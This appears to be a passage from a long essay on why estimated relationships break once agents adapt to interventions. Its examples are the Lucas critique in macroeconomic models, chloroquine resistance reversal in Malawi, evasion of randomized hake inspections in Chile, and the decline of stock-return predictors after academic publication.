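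| Break in the inflation equation in simulations by Lubik and Surico | Chow test finds it | Corrected test finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak response to inflation, then a strong one (82 and 61 quarters of data) | 9% | 45% |
| The same change, with 150 quarters before and after | 19% | 78% |
| Strong response, then a stronger one | 10% | 23% |

With only as much data as economists actually had, even the corrected test misses more than half of the breaks, and for output it finds only 17% of them.

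The last row narrows the disagreement between the two papers. When inflation rises and a central bank raises interest rates by less, borrowing becomes cheaper after allowing for inflation, which encourages spending and pushes inflation up further. People's fear of inflation can then be enough to cause it. Lubik and Surico assumed that this was the situation in the 1970s and that the Federal Reserve ended it around 1980. Rudebusch's method required the economy to stay stable under each rule, so where the estimated early response of interest rates to inflation was below one, he raised it to 1.1. His simulations therefore left out the kind of change that altered behaviour most in Lubik and Surico's, and without that change the critique is hard to detect in either paper.

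Lubik and Surico applied their corrected test to American data from 1960 to 2005 and found breaks in all three equations, which they dated to 1980 for interest rates, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output. The critique would predict this order, but three dates are weak evidence, and other things changed in those years. One rival explanation is that, by luck, shocks to the economy became smaller. In their model, either better policy or smaller shocks could make inflation and output steadier, but only better policy also made inflation less persistent, as it became in reality. This favours the critique if their model is roughly right about how the economy works.

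### Texas and Illinois

A more direct approach is to separate people's expectations from the rest of the Phillips curve. The most influential episode for this question began in 1979, when Paul Volcker took charge of the Federal Reserve and tightened policy sharply. Unemployment rose and inflation fell fast, and many economists inferred that unemployment had a powerful effect on inflation then. On this reading, the effect has since almost disappeared. Stock and Watson estimate that an extra percentage point of unemployment reduced inflation by 0.67 points a year between 1960 and 1983, but by only 0.03 between 2000 and 2019.

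The invented economy shows how such a reading could go wrong. Suppose people expect 8% inflation and unemployment is 5%, so inflation is 8%. A strict new governor arrives, unemployment rises to 7%, and people now expect only 4% inflation. Inflation is then 4 + (5 − 7) = 2%. It has fallen six points while unemployment has risen two, so each extra point of unemployment appears to lower inflation by three points. The true effect is still one point, so higher unemployment caused two points of the fall and lower expectations caused the other four.

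Comparing regions removes this confusion, because every state has the same central bank. If unemployment is 8% in Texas and 6% in Illinois, and people in both states expect 4% inflation, the equation gives inflation of 1% in Texas and 3% in Illinois. Inflation is two points lower where unemployment is two points higher, which is the true slope. Nakamura (2022) uses the same two states to explain the method in lecture slides.

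Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, built price indexes for American states going back to 1978. They focused on goods and services bought locally, such as restaurant meals, because a firm that sets one price for the whole country will not respond to unemployment in a single state. When they compared states, the curve was about twice as steep before 1990 as afterwards. When they also included nationwide changes, it was 50 to 100 times as steep. The slope was small even in the early 1980s, but long-run expectations of inflation fell by about four percentage points between 1981 and 1986, which accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in core inflation (inflation without food and energy).

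These results support Lucas on the point that matters most for policy, which is that the old curve failed mainly because people changed their expectations of the central bank. A planner who expected the 1980s pattern to return would have badly overestimated how much higher unemployment lowers inflation. But part of the relationship lasted. The slope between states changed by a factor of two, far less than the simple national curve suggests, so it is the more autonomous of the two relationships in Haavelmo's terms. A central bank still can't use this slope to predict inflation without knowing what people will expect.

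### Predicting the response

Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of policy when it followed rules that the public knew and understood, since people and economists would then be trying to forecast the same thing. One example is a tax credit that a government introduces automatically in every recession. For one-off measures with no announced pattern, he saw no hope of an accurate forecast, because nobody could tell how people would interpret them. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

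*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) argues that Lucas overstated the difficulty. It treats his critique as a problem of estimating parameters when policy and the economy affect each other, and proposes standard remedies. One is to use policy surprises, measuring what happens after a central bank departs from its usual rule.

A single surprise change in policy does not show what a new rule would do. Suppose that after a rise in costs, a proposed rule would set interest rates one point higher this year and half a point higher next year than the present rule would. An older method, from Sims and Zha, imitates the proposed rule with a surprise rate increase of the right size each year. But the method assumes that people still expect the present rule to hold, so next year's increase surprises them. If the new rule had been announced, they would have planned for that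 increase.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, avoid the problem by combining surprises that all become known at the start. In an invented case, past data show that an unexpected one-point rise this year lowers inflation by 0.4 points, and that news of a one-point rise next year lowers it by 0.6 points. The proposed path consists of one whole surprise of the first kind and half of one of the second:

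$$1 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7 \text{ points}$$

People in this calculation expect the same interest rates as they would under the new rule. Under that rule, interest rates depend on inflation, which in turn depends on interest rates, so one has to find the combination of surprises for which the rule holds after both have adjusted.

The method assumes that policy affects people only through the interest rates they expect, whatever the reason for those rates. It also assumes that effects are proportional, so that a rise twice as large does twice as much, in good times and bad. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models satisfy the first assumption. It fails if the central bank knows more than the public, because people then also learn about the economy from each decision. In principle, the method also needs a different surprise for every period that the new path covers. McKay and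 Wolf had two, a short-lived change in interest rates and a more gradual one. They used these to study how a shock to investment would play out under five alternative policies, and could imitate all of them quite accurately except a policy of holding interest rates fixed.

This is progress because it requires no detailed model of what people want or how they plan. But McKay and Wolf warn that their method works better for changes in how a central bank responds to economic ups and downs than for changes in its inflation target. The move from 2% to 4% in the invented economy is a change in the target, so the method handles this textbook case of the critique poorly.

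Later work has not removed the limits. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) extends the approach and describes its result as a condition under which such predictions hold, not a solution to the critique. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) proposes a way to choose between policies using past surprises, but concedes that people would notice if the surprises kept going in the same direction. It mentions a defence by Leeper and Zha, and by Sims and Zha, that a small enough change may go unnoticed for a long time. This defence is reasonable for a central bank adjusting interest rates slightly, but it does not help a government considering a major reform, which has more to lose from a wrong prediction.

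### Whether tastes and technology stay the same

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models on "deep" parameters, which describe people's tastes and the available technology. If a household's patience or its dislike of overtime does not depend on interest-rate policy, a model that derives the household's best decisions from them should still hold when the policy changes.

Estrella and Fuhrer tested this and reported that some forward-looking models were less stable than the backward-looking ones they were meant to replace. The forward-looking models also fitted the data much worse. Backward-looking equations explained 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output, while the forward-looking versions did worse than predicting the average. This measure is not entirely fair to the forward-looking equations, because Estrella and Fuhrer had to estimate them differently,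 but the gap is very wide.

These results do not imply that tastes had changed. If a model is wrong about what people want, what limits they face or how they form expectations, its supposedly deep parameters will absorb the error and change when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer conclude that economists have to test each model's stability, whatever theory it rests on. Rudebusch quotes Lucas and Sargent themselves making much the same point.

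Lucas says in a footnote that some drift in economic relationships comes from technological change rather than from people adapting to policy. In his version of the Phillips curve, one parameter measures how readily sellers shift production from one year to another. He expected it to be reasonably stable, but it depends partly on how well goods keep in storage. Better warehouses could change it even if policy and tastes stayed the same.

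Tastes are harder to observe, and a long-lasting policy might shape them. For example, children who grow up with free taxi rides may never want to drive, and would then behave differently from their parents even if the vouchers stopped.

Lubik and Surico ask whether the newer models are themselves exposed to the critique, because most of them take the central bank's rule as given without explaining why the bank follows it. If the bank changes its rule whenever its view of the economy changes, people who understand this will expect it to change again, and a model that assumes they expect the present rule to last forever will predict their behaviour wrongly.

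## Processes that adapt to defeat an intervention

Households that decide against buying a car because taxi vouchers have become permanent change how well the scheme works, but they gain nothing if it fails. Smugglers do gain when a border patrol fails, and resistant parasites gain when a drug fails. Optimisation against the agent is selection or choice that favours whatever makes the agent's intervention fail. It requires four things:

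- Variation: the parasites, smugglers or firms differ in ways that affect whether the intervention works on them.
- A gain: those that escape the intervention do better than those that don't.
- A way to spread: offspring inherit whatever made the escape possible, or others copy it.
- Time: enough generations or attempts pass before the agent acts again.

A process can adapt to defeat an intervention without a mind directing it. Insecticide-treated nets protect people while they are in bed. A mosquito that bites in the early evening or late morning is less likely to touch a net, so it tends to live longer and leave more offspring. If the offspring inherit its habits, such mosquitoes become more common. *Putting evolution in elimination* (Huijben and Paaijmans, 2017) reports that several species have rapidly shifted their biting times in this way. It stresses that mosquitoes and parasites adapt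 only to present conditions and cannot anticipate future ones.

Drift does not meet the second condition. A taxi that breaks down earns no more when a patient misses an appointment as a result, so the taxis that do the most damage to the voucher scheme gain no advantage.

Whether the mosquitoes' new habits cause a transfer failure or a non-interference failure depends on who counts as the agent, as with the doctor and the resistant germs.

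### Why an opponent is not noise

A guard can watch only one of two gates. According to the records, smugglers have used gate A 80% of the time.

Suppose first that smugglers use gate A on 80% of days because the road to gate B floods on those days. The guard should then always watch gate A. He will miss a fifth of the smugglers, but this uncertainty is random noise, because their choice of gate doesn't depend on where he stands. Longer records would give him a better estimate of how many he will miss.

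Now suppose that the smugglers prefer gate A but can change their minds. If the guard always watches gate A, the smugglers will eventually notice and use gate B. Longer records would only have given him a more precise estimate of a habit that was about to end. His errors now depend on his own rule and occur at whichever gate it protects least.

| The guard's rule | Caught if the smugglers keep their habit | Caught once they have learned the rule |
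|---|---|---|
| Always watch A | 80% | 0% |
| Watch A 80% of the time, at random | 68% | 20% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |

The second rule has the guard watch each gate as often as smugglers use it. It catches $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of smugglers who keep their habit, but those who learn the rule switch to gate B, where the guard is only 20% of the time. If he watches gate A with probability $p$, smugglers who know this use whichever gate he watches less, and the fraction he catches is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This fraction is highest when $p$ is one half.

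The coin toss lowers the guard's catch rate by 30 percentage points if the smugglers never adapt. Whether it is still the better choice depends on the probability $L$ that they have learned. Always watching gate A catches $0.8 \times (1 - L)$ on average, which falls below 50% once $L$ exceeds 37.5%. A guard who has just arrived might reasonably start at gate A, but he would be unwise to stay there for a year.

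The coin toss doesn't use the 80% figure, so it isn't affected when that figure goes out of date. It does depend on other knowledge, such as how well the guard can see at each gate. If gate B is dark and he spots only half the smugglers who pass him there, he should watch it two-thirds of the time, which gives smugglers a one-in-three chance of being caught whichever gate they use. If the smugglers dig a tunnel, every rule in the table fails.

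### Chloroquine in Malawi

Malaria parasites live in red blood cells and digest haemoglobin, which releases a toxic substance called haem. The parasite normally turns haem into harmless crystals. Chloroquine, the standard malaria drug in much of the world from the late 1940s, binds to haem before it can crystallise, so the haem poisons the parasite. Resistant parasites have a mutation in a transport protein of the compartment where they digest haemoglobin. Chico, Pittrof and colleagues (2008), in *Azithromycin-chloroquine and the intermittent preventive treatment of malaria in pregnancy*, note that researchers still disagree about how the altered protein protects the parasite. Researchers agree that the mutation is associated with resistance, so laboratories can use it as a marker and test for it in a drop of blood.

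Chloroquine-resistant malaria appeared in Africa in the 1970s. *Azithromycin plus chloroquine* (Chico and Chandramohan, 2011) reports that chloroquine treatment was failing in as many as 57.8% of cases in Malawi by 1993. That year Malawi became the first African country to replace the drug nationwide, switching to sulphadoxine-pyrimethamine (SP), a combination of two older drugs.

*Reemergence of Chloroquine-Sensitive Plasmodium falciparum Malaria after Cessation of Chloroquine Use* (Kublin, Cortese and colleagues, 2003) reports that the prevalence of the resistance marker fell from 85% in 1992 to 13% in 2000. In 2001, researchers gave chloroquine to 63 adults who carried the parasite without feeling ill, and it cleared all 63 infections. These adults had partial immunity, which helps a drug clear the infection, so a trial in sick children was a harder test. Laufer and colleagues began one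 in 2005, randomly assigning 210 children to chloroquine or SP and following them for 28 days, according to HealthDay's *Chloroquine Returns as Anti-Malarial Drug in Malawi*. Among the children analyzed, chloroquine cured 79 of 80, while SP cured 18.4% of 87.

A doctor who left Malawi in 1993 and returned in 2005 would therefore have been wrong about both drugs. She would have correctly remembered that chloroquine often failed and that the government had chosen SP to replace it. If she had acted on this, she would have given sick children SP, which no longer worked.

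### How fast the parasites changed

The speed of the reversal shows how large a disadvantage the resistant parasites had. Suppose that a resistant parasite leaves $w_R$ descendants per generation on average and a sensitive one $w_S$. The ratio of resistant to sensitive parasites is then multiplied by $w_R/w_S$ in each generation. If $p_t$ is the resistant share after $t$ generations, taking logarithms gives

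$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + t \times \ln\frac{w_R}{w_S}$$

The expression on the left is the log-odds of resistance. Under steady selection it changes by the same amount in every generation, whereas the percentage does not. For Malawi:

- 1992: $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$
- 2000: $\ln(0.13/0.87) = -1.90$

The log-odds of resistance fell by about 3.6 in eight years, or 0.45 a year, so the ratio of resistant to sensitive parasites shrank by a little over a third each year. At that constant rate, the resistant share would have been about 70% in 1994, 48% in 1996 and 27% in 1998. A health ministry that checked after two years would have seen a modest change and might have concluded that withdrawal was hardly working, even though the resistant parasites' disadvantage was the same throughout.

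With three parasite generations a year, a fall of 0.45 means that resistant parasites left about 14% fewer descendants per generation than sensitive ones. Mwai, Ochong and colleagues (2009), in *Chloroquine resistance before and after its withdrawal in Kenya*, fitted a curve to the Malawian data, assumed the decline took nine years, and got 12%. They also note that the percentages from Malawi are somewhat too high because the study there counted infections with both resistant and sensitive parasites as resistant.

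### Why the reversal points to selection

Selection explains why one particular mutation became rarer after people stopped using the drug it protects against, provided that the mutation is a handicap when no drug is present. Chico and Chandramohan consider such a handicap the most likely reason for the rapid return of sensitivity. Treatment can also fail because tablets are of poor quality or patients take too few of them, and a resistant lineage might become common by luck, but none of this explains the mutation's decline after drug use stopped.

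Withdrawing an intervention therefore helps to distinguish a process that adapted to defeat it from one that drifted for other reasons. If cardiologists stopped prescribing beta-blockers for ten years, the drugs would not become more useful to patients with normal heart function, because prescribing them did not cause the benefit to disappear.

Mwai and colleagues report that while the marker of chloroquine resistance was becoming less common in Malawi, mutations that protect the same parasites against pyrimethamine, one of the two ingredients of SP, rose from 15% to above 80% within nine years. Both changes fit how much people were using each drug. A general change in Malawi's patients, mosquitoes or laboratories could hardly have pushed the two in opposite directions.

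*Return of chloroquine-susceptible falciparum malaria in Malawi was a reexpansion* (2010) uses genetic evidence to trace the recovery of chloroquine sensitivity to diverse sensitive parasites, which had presumably survived in small numbers while the drug was in use. If a new mutation had restored sensitivity, the sensitive parasites would have descended from a few recent ancestors and closely resembled one another around the resistance gene. In *Drug resistance reversal*, Pennings (2026) compares the return of sensitive parasites to England's peppered moths, which darkened when pollution blackened the trees and became pale again when the trees did.

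Other reversals make it less likely that the first was a coincidence. Pennings lists large declines in chloroquine resistance in Zambia, Tanzania, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. In Vietnam, more than 80% of parasites were resistant to another drug, piperaquine, until the country replaced it as the first choice in 2020. A year and a half later, resistance was close to zero.

### Where resistance stayed

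In Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, the same chloroquine marker fell much more slowly. Mwai and colleagues found that it dropped from about 94% in 1993 to 63% in 2006, or only 0.17 a year in log-odds. They estimated that resistant parasites there were 5% less fit than sensitive ones, compared with 12% in Malawi, and predicted that the marker would not drop below 10% until 2023.

The decline in Kilifi began before Kenya officially withdrew chloroquine in 1999 and did not noticeably speed up afterwards. Selection could still account for this timing, because it depends on the drugs people take, whatever the official policy. Mwai and colleagues think that people had already begun to abandon a drug that often failed, and that some chloroquine stayed in circulation after the ban. Both explanations are reasonable, but chloroquine also remained on sale in private shops in Malawi, as Chico and colleagues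 note, and resistance still fell quickly there. Without figures on how much chloroquine people took in each country, the difference in speed is only partly explained.

Resistance to SP is harder to reconcile with the expectation that withdrawing a drug will make it effective again. Many countries stopped using SP as their main treatment in the 2000s, but resistance has not fallen widely. Huijben and Paaijmans cite a study in which a more resistant type became more common while use was declining. The mutations may do the parasite little or no harm. Selection may also have continued, because health services still give SP to pregnant women to prevent malaria.

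Withdrawal has had similarly mixed results in bacteria. After Denmark banned the antibiotic avoparcin in farm animals in 1995, the resistant share of one bacterium in chickens fell from about 75% to 20% in two years. In Britain, doctors cut prescriptions of sulfonamide antibiotics from around 3 million in 1991 to 77,000 in 1999, but resistance in the gut bacterium *E. coli* stayed high. The resistance genes may not have harmed the bacteria. They may also have sat next to genes that protected against other antibiotics, so that use of those antibiotics preserved both. Pennings, who reports both cases, deliberately collected successes and warns that researchers may never publish the failures, so such a collection can't be used to estimate how often withdrawal works.

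These cases make the test one-sided. A fall in resistance after people stop using a drug is strong evidence of selection, but selection may also have caused resistance that persists. A mutation that spread because it was useful would not be expected to disappear unless it also made the organism less likely to survive or reproduce. Sensitivity can also return for reasons other than stopping the drug. In South America, a new mutation made resistant parasites sensitive to chloroquine again, but it may also protect them against piperaquine, so the use of piperaquine could have favoured it.

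### Fish inspections in Chile

People can adapt within weeks because they can learn from experience without waiting for a new generation. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) recorded how people did this in an experiment on illegal fish sales. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. The researchers persuaded the national fisheries service to let them decide at random where and how it enforced the ban in 2015.

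Fish vendors in Chile move between street markets in fixed groups, called circuits, and typically return to each market twice a week. The experiment covered 106 circuits. In 83 of them, inspectors searched the stalls for hake, confiscated what they found and fined the vendors $200, about two weeks' earnings. Inspectors visited 39 of these circuits on a regular schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and the other 44 on days that varied from week to week. They visited 34 of the 83 several times a week and the other 49 once a week. Some neighbourhoods also received letters, flyers and posters asking people not to buy hake in September.

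Inspectors' records would have missed any vendor who had learned to fool inspectors, so Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak sent 29 "mystery shoppers" to try to buy hake. The shoppers, mostly women in their forties, looked like ordinary customers and did not know which markets were under inspection.

The shoppers found two evasions. Some vendors took the hake off display and kept it in a cooler behind the price board for customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish from August, before the ban. That was illegal too, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls with a freezer were no more likely to sell "frozen" hake than stalls without one. After inspections began, the shoppers found neither evasion in markets far from the inspected ones.

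Vendors also learned where inspectors did not go. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake at the markets and on the weekdays without inspections. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because the fisheries service itself chose which market in a circuit to visit.

| Type of inspection | Effect on the share of stalls selling hake in any form |
|---|---|
| Regular schedule | −6.0 points |
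| Varying schedule | −19.2 points |
| One visit a week | −16.2 points |
| Several visits a week | −7.0 points |

If predictability had no effect, the difference between regular and varying schedules would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The regular schedule had no clear effect. More frequent visits appeared to work less well, but a gap of that size would arise by chance 28% of the time, so this surprising result needs confirmation.

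The estimated effect of inspections also depended on the outcome measured. Inspections reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, but reduced the share selling hake in any form by only 13.0 points, an estimate not clearly different from zero. An agency that checked only what was on display would have overestimated how much fish it was saving.

### What each visit taught the vendors

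Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the pattern with a model in which every inspection has two effects. It makes the vendor expect more inspections, which discourages her from selling, and it shows her how inspectors search, which helps her to avoid the next fine. Let $v$ be her profit from selling hake, $F$ the fine, $q$ the chance of an inspection as she sees it, $g$ the chance that hiding the fish will save her from a fine, and $c$ the cost of hiding it. Her expected profit is

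$$v - Fq \quad \text{if she sells openly}$$

$$v - Fq(1-g) - c \quad \text{if she hides the fish}$$

Suppose she makes $20 on a day's hake, hiding it costs her $5, and she expects an inspection on one day in five. These numbers are invented, but the $200 fine is real. Selling openly gives her $20 - 200 \times 0.2 = -20$ dollars, and hiding the fish is even worse before she knows how to fool the inspectors, so she stops selling. A few visits later, she notices that inspectors rarely open the coolers, and $g$ rises to 0.7. Hiding the fish now gives her $20 - 200 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 - 5 = 3$ dollars, so she starts selling again, even though the fine and the number of inspections haven't changed.

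In this model, more frequent visits can temporarily backfire because they teach vendors faster. In simulations by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, frequent inspections worked worse than less frequent ones for a while, but better in the long run, once vendors had learned all they could under either schedule. Doubling the inspections would also stop the vendor in the example, since hiding the fish would then lose her $9 a day. The experiment lasted one month, so it did not test the long-run prediction.

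The shoppers' reports are consistent with learning. Hiding and "freezing" were rare at the beginning of September, but in the last week nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits did one or the other. Few stalls were still selling it by then, though. Over the whole period after inspections began, 7.2% of stalls in inspected circuits sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak had registered the main comparison in advance but not the tests of learning. Sales fell by 36 points even in markets with neither inspections nor flyers, so every estimate is the difference between two large declines.

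The first week's results came from vendors who had not yet learned about the coolers. An agency that planned the next September's inspections from those results would have a transfer failure, because the vendors would already know about the coolers, whatever the agency did the following year. Evasion can take longer to develop than it did in Chile. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention a scheme in India to penalise nurses who missed work. It worked at first, but health officials had completely undermined it within 18 months.

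### Randomising and keeping the rule secret

Random inspections prevent people from learning when they can safely break the rule. In Chile, the random schedule cost about $69,000, compared with $63,000 for the regular one, because inspectors had to be available for longer. But it saved about three times as many fish, so the cost per fish saved was $4.51, compared with $13.11 under the regular schedule.

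Randomising can spread an agent's effort too thinly, however. The vendor with a profit of $20 sells openly as long as she thinks the chance of an inspection is below 10%. If inspectors can manage only an 8% chance at each of two markets, she sells at both. If they make all their visits to one market, the chance there rises to 16% and she stops selling there. With enough inspectors for a 15% chance at each market, spreading the visits stops her at both, while concentrating them would stop her at only one. The coin toss was the guard's best rule because he wanted to catch as many smugglers as possible, but an agency that wants to deter people has to make the risk high enough to stop them in at least one place.

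Choosing measures at random to prevent gaming can also be unfair. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) considers how organisations can stop people from gaming the measures used to judge them. If an employer picks at random which parts of the work will count towards a bonus, employees gain less from concentrating on any one part. But two people who worked equally well may receive different bonuses, and both may decide that effort is pointless.

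Keeping the rule secret avoids the lottery but causes similar resentment, since people cannot check whether a hidden rule treats them fairly. Secrecy also weakens over time, as Manheim points out, because people can work out what an organisation rewards by watching who gets the rewards, and officials may leak the rule, especially if good results make them look good too. He thinks secrecy works best when an organisation uses a rule once and then replaces it, as schools do when they write a new exam every year. Even then, students who know what kinds of questions usually come up have an advantage.

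Secrecy does not protect an intervention against selection. The resistant parasites in Malawi spread because they survived, and they would have done so even if the government had kept its change of drug policy secret.

### Combining and rotating

Combining interventions makes it harder for any variant to escape. If one parasite in a million resists drug A, one in a million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, then only one in a trillion resists both. A parasite that resists only one drug gains nothing, because the other kills it.

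This protection requires that both drugs work, act in different ways and reach the same parasites at the same time. SP is itself a combination, and resistance to it spread quickly. Current malaria treatments pair an artemisinin drug, which acts fast and leaves the body quickly, with a partner that lasts longer, so the partner is alone in the blood for part of the time. Yet resistance to artemisinin came first, perhaps because people in South-East Asia had earlier taken it on its own. Nets with two insecticides have the same weakness if mosquitoes already resist one of them. Huijben and Paaijmans report that the combination nets under development in 2017 had this problem, because one of the two insecticides was still a pyrethroid and resistance to pyrethroids was widespread.

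Each drug added to a combination costs money, may have side effects, and is one more drug exposed to resistance. Manheim warns that in organisations each new measure gives people another thing to game, and adding measures achieves nothing if one trick defeats them all. For example, testing pupils in five subjects instead of two does not help if they cheat in every test.

Rotation means using one intervention until its target adapts, then switching to another while the first regains its effectiveness. *Monitoring antimalarial drug resistance* raised this possibility after chloroquine became effective again in Malawi. Rotation works only if resistant parasites are at a disadvantage when the drug isn't in use, so it suits piperaquine much better than sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine (SP).

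Malawi replaced chloroquine in 1993, and the resistance marker took about seven more years to fall to 13%. Resistance to pyrimethamine gained at least 0.35 in log-odds a year while people were using SP. If chloroquine resistance returned at that speed, it would rise from 13% to 50% in roughly five to six years. The drug would thus spend more time recovering than working, and patients would need another effective drug in the meantime. Malawi's substitute, SP, was curing fewer than one child in five by the end. Neighbouring countries would also have to rotate drugs together, because travellers carry parasites across borders. The researchers quoted in Science News' *Malaria Reversal* thought that the whole continent would have to coordinate before chloroquine could regain a prominent role.

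Researchers are still uncertain which of these methods works best against resistance. Huijben and Paaijmans describe a model in which mixing insecticides is better when they kill reliably and few mosquitoes are exposed to them, while using one after another is safer when they do not kill reliably. They found little field evidence, and none that establishes how often to rotate insecticides. One alternative is to leave some areas untreated so that sensitive insects survive there and keep resistance rare. Farmers do this with crops, but in malaria control it would mean leaving people unprotected.

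### Reducing the gain from evasion

These defences all make escape harder, but an intervention can also make escape less advantageous. The malaria parasite has to develop inside a mosquito for roughly 10 to 14 days before the mosquito can infect anybody. An insecticide that killed only older mosquitoes could therefore prevent many infections, and resistance would spread slowly because these mosquitoes would already have laid most of their eggs. However, young mosquitoes would go on biting, and the idea still needs solid field evidence.

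In Chile, the information campaign's flyers and letters made fewer customers want hake, so vendors could earn less from it. The campaign lowered the share of stalls selling hake in any form by about 13 points, as much as inspections did on average, although this estimate is also imprecise. Vendors in circuits with only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any fish, since doing so would not have won back lost customers. The campaign cost $4.98 per fish saved, slightly more than inspections on a varying schedule. The government still chose to expand it in 2016, partly because vendors might have found new ways around the inspections.

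## Findings and predictions that change what they describe

A finding can go out of date because people have read it. Fish vendors in Chile had to work out the inspectors' habits for themselves, but investors can read about patterns in share prices in academic journals, and trading on a pattern weakens it. People can also make a forecast wrong, or right, by acting on it.

### Stock returns after publication

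Finance researchers have published hundreds of characteristics that predict which shares will do better than others. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep doing well. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies, with data up to 2013. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the best prospects and selling borrowed shares in the fifth with the worst. They compared three periods:

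| Period | Estimated return per month | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.432% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.245% | 58% |

Like other striking published results, these patterns owe some of their success to luck. That luck ends with the sample, on average 56 months before publication, so the 26% fall in returns between the end of the sample and publication includes the whole effect of luck. It may also include the effect of traders who acted on an early draft, which makes 26% an upper bound on statistical error. Luck therefore explains at most 26 points of the total 58-point fall after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining points, at least 32, to investors who learned about the patterns from the publication.

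Trading on an unusually high return can reduce it without eliminating it. Suppose a share costs £100 and will be worth £108 in a year, while comparable shares return 5%. Investors who notice this buy the share, which pushes up its price. At £102.86 it would also return 5%, and nobody would have a reason to prefer it. But if buying and selling costs investors one percentage point of return, they stop at £101.89, where the share returns 6%. The extra return has then fallen from 3 points to 1.

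The data fit this account. After publication, returns were lower for predictors that rely on shares that are cheap and safe to trade, but they did not disappear altogether. Trading volume in the affected shares rose, and investors sold more borrowed shares in companies with poor predicted returns.

### What a trader assumes

These predictors are regularities, not causal relationships. Momentum does not imply that a company could improve next year's returns by pushing up its own share price this year. A trader who uses momentum intervenes on her own portfolio, not on the companies. Her causal claim is that buying one group of shares and selling the other will earn her about the difference researchers measured. This is true only if the pattern lasts until she trades and her own orders are too small to move prices.

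How long the pattern is likely to last depends on why it exists. McLean and Pontiff cite the economist John Cochrane's argument that publicity should not affect an extra return that compensates investors for risk, because people who learn about it still won't want the risk. If the return instead comes from a pricing mistake, the trader profits only if other people correct the mistake after she buys, and people who have read the same paper may correct it before then.

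When a small investor relies on an old paper and earns less than expected, the part of the shortfall due to luck is a learning failure. The part due to other readers acting on the paper is a transfer failure for the investor but a non-interference failure for the readers as a group. Drug resistance was likewise a transfer failure for one doctor but a non-interference failure for the profession as a whole.

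### Is publication the cause?

Trading became much cheaper over the same decades, which would also have helped investors remove pricing mistakes. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) reports that the median predictor earned about 0.48% a month up to 2005 and about 0.19% afterwards, and attributes the fall to publication and the arrival of cheap electronic trading. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) notes that changes in risk, changes in the sample and chance can also make returns fall in the same way.

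McLean and Pontiff tried to exclude such general changes by comparing those of the 97 predictors that were already published in a given month with those that were not. Cheaper trading should have affected both groups, yet after this adjustment, returns on the published predictors were still 53% below their original level.

Evidence from unpublished patterns fits their explanation less well. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) takes 29,000 computer-generated strategies based on accounting figures and keeps those that did well in the years the published studies covered. After those years, these strategies earned about as much as the published ones. Publication may therefore matter less than it seems. But professional traders can also search accounting figures by computer, so a pattern could become widely known without appearing in a journal.

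The clearest contrary evidence comes from outside the United States. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Returns there fell by 62%, close to McLean and Pontiff's figure. Investors in London or Tokyo can read the same journals, so knowledge alone evidently isn't enough to remove a pattern. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading preserve the patterns in other markets. Consistent with this, they sometimes found a decline in the major foreign markets when they looked only at large companies or at the patterns that had been most profitable.

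Unless the patterns were always weaker in America than abroad, luck alone does not explain how far American returns fell after publication. Researchers had found most of the patterns in American data, so luck would have inflated the original American returns but not the foreign ones. If that were the whole explanation, American returns should have fallen only to roughly the foreign level. In the major foreign markets, returns after the original sample period were about two-thirds as large as the original American returns, but American returns fell to 38% of their original level after publication.

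Another way to measure luck is to look at returns in the years before the original sample, when nobody could have read the study. Jacobs and Müller discuss work by Linnainmaa and Roberts, who did this for 36 accounting-based predictors and found that returns were about 60% lower both before and after the original sample than during it. That suggests luck played a large role, unless markets were different in the earlier period.

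Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, estimate that luck accounts for only 10% to 15% of the original returns. They argue that the 26% figure is imprecise, because the periods between sample and publication are short, and that it is compatible with anything from 0% to 46%. They base their own estimate on how often luck alone would produce results as strong as the published ones. In their data, 74 of the 207 predictors are each so strong that luck would produce a result like it about once in 16,000 attempts. If their estimate is right, 43 to 48 of McLean and Pontiff's 58 points reflect real change.

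In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) measured how much each predictor's return relative to its risk fell. Publication year alone explained 30% of the differences in these declines, and each later year added about five percentage points to the decline. This fits both explanations, since later researchers may have had to search harder for a pattern, and later traders may have reacted faster. Signs of luck, such as a complicated formula or a result that depends on a few extreme observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily investors could trade on a pattern explained very little more.

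This is evidence against informed trading as a reason some predictors fade more than others, but it is weaker evidence about whether trading caused the average decline. If traders had halved the return on every predictor, trading would explain none of the differences between predictors but a large part of the overall fall.

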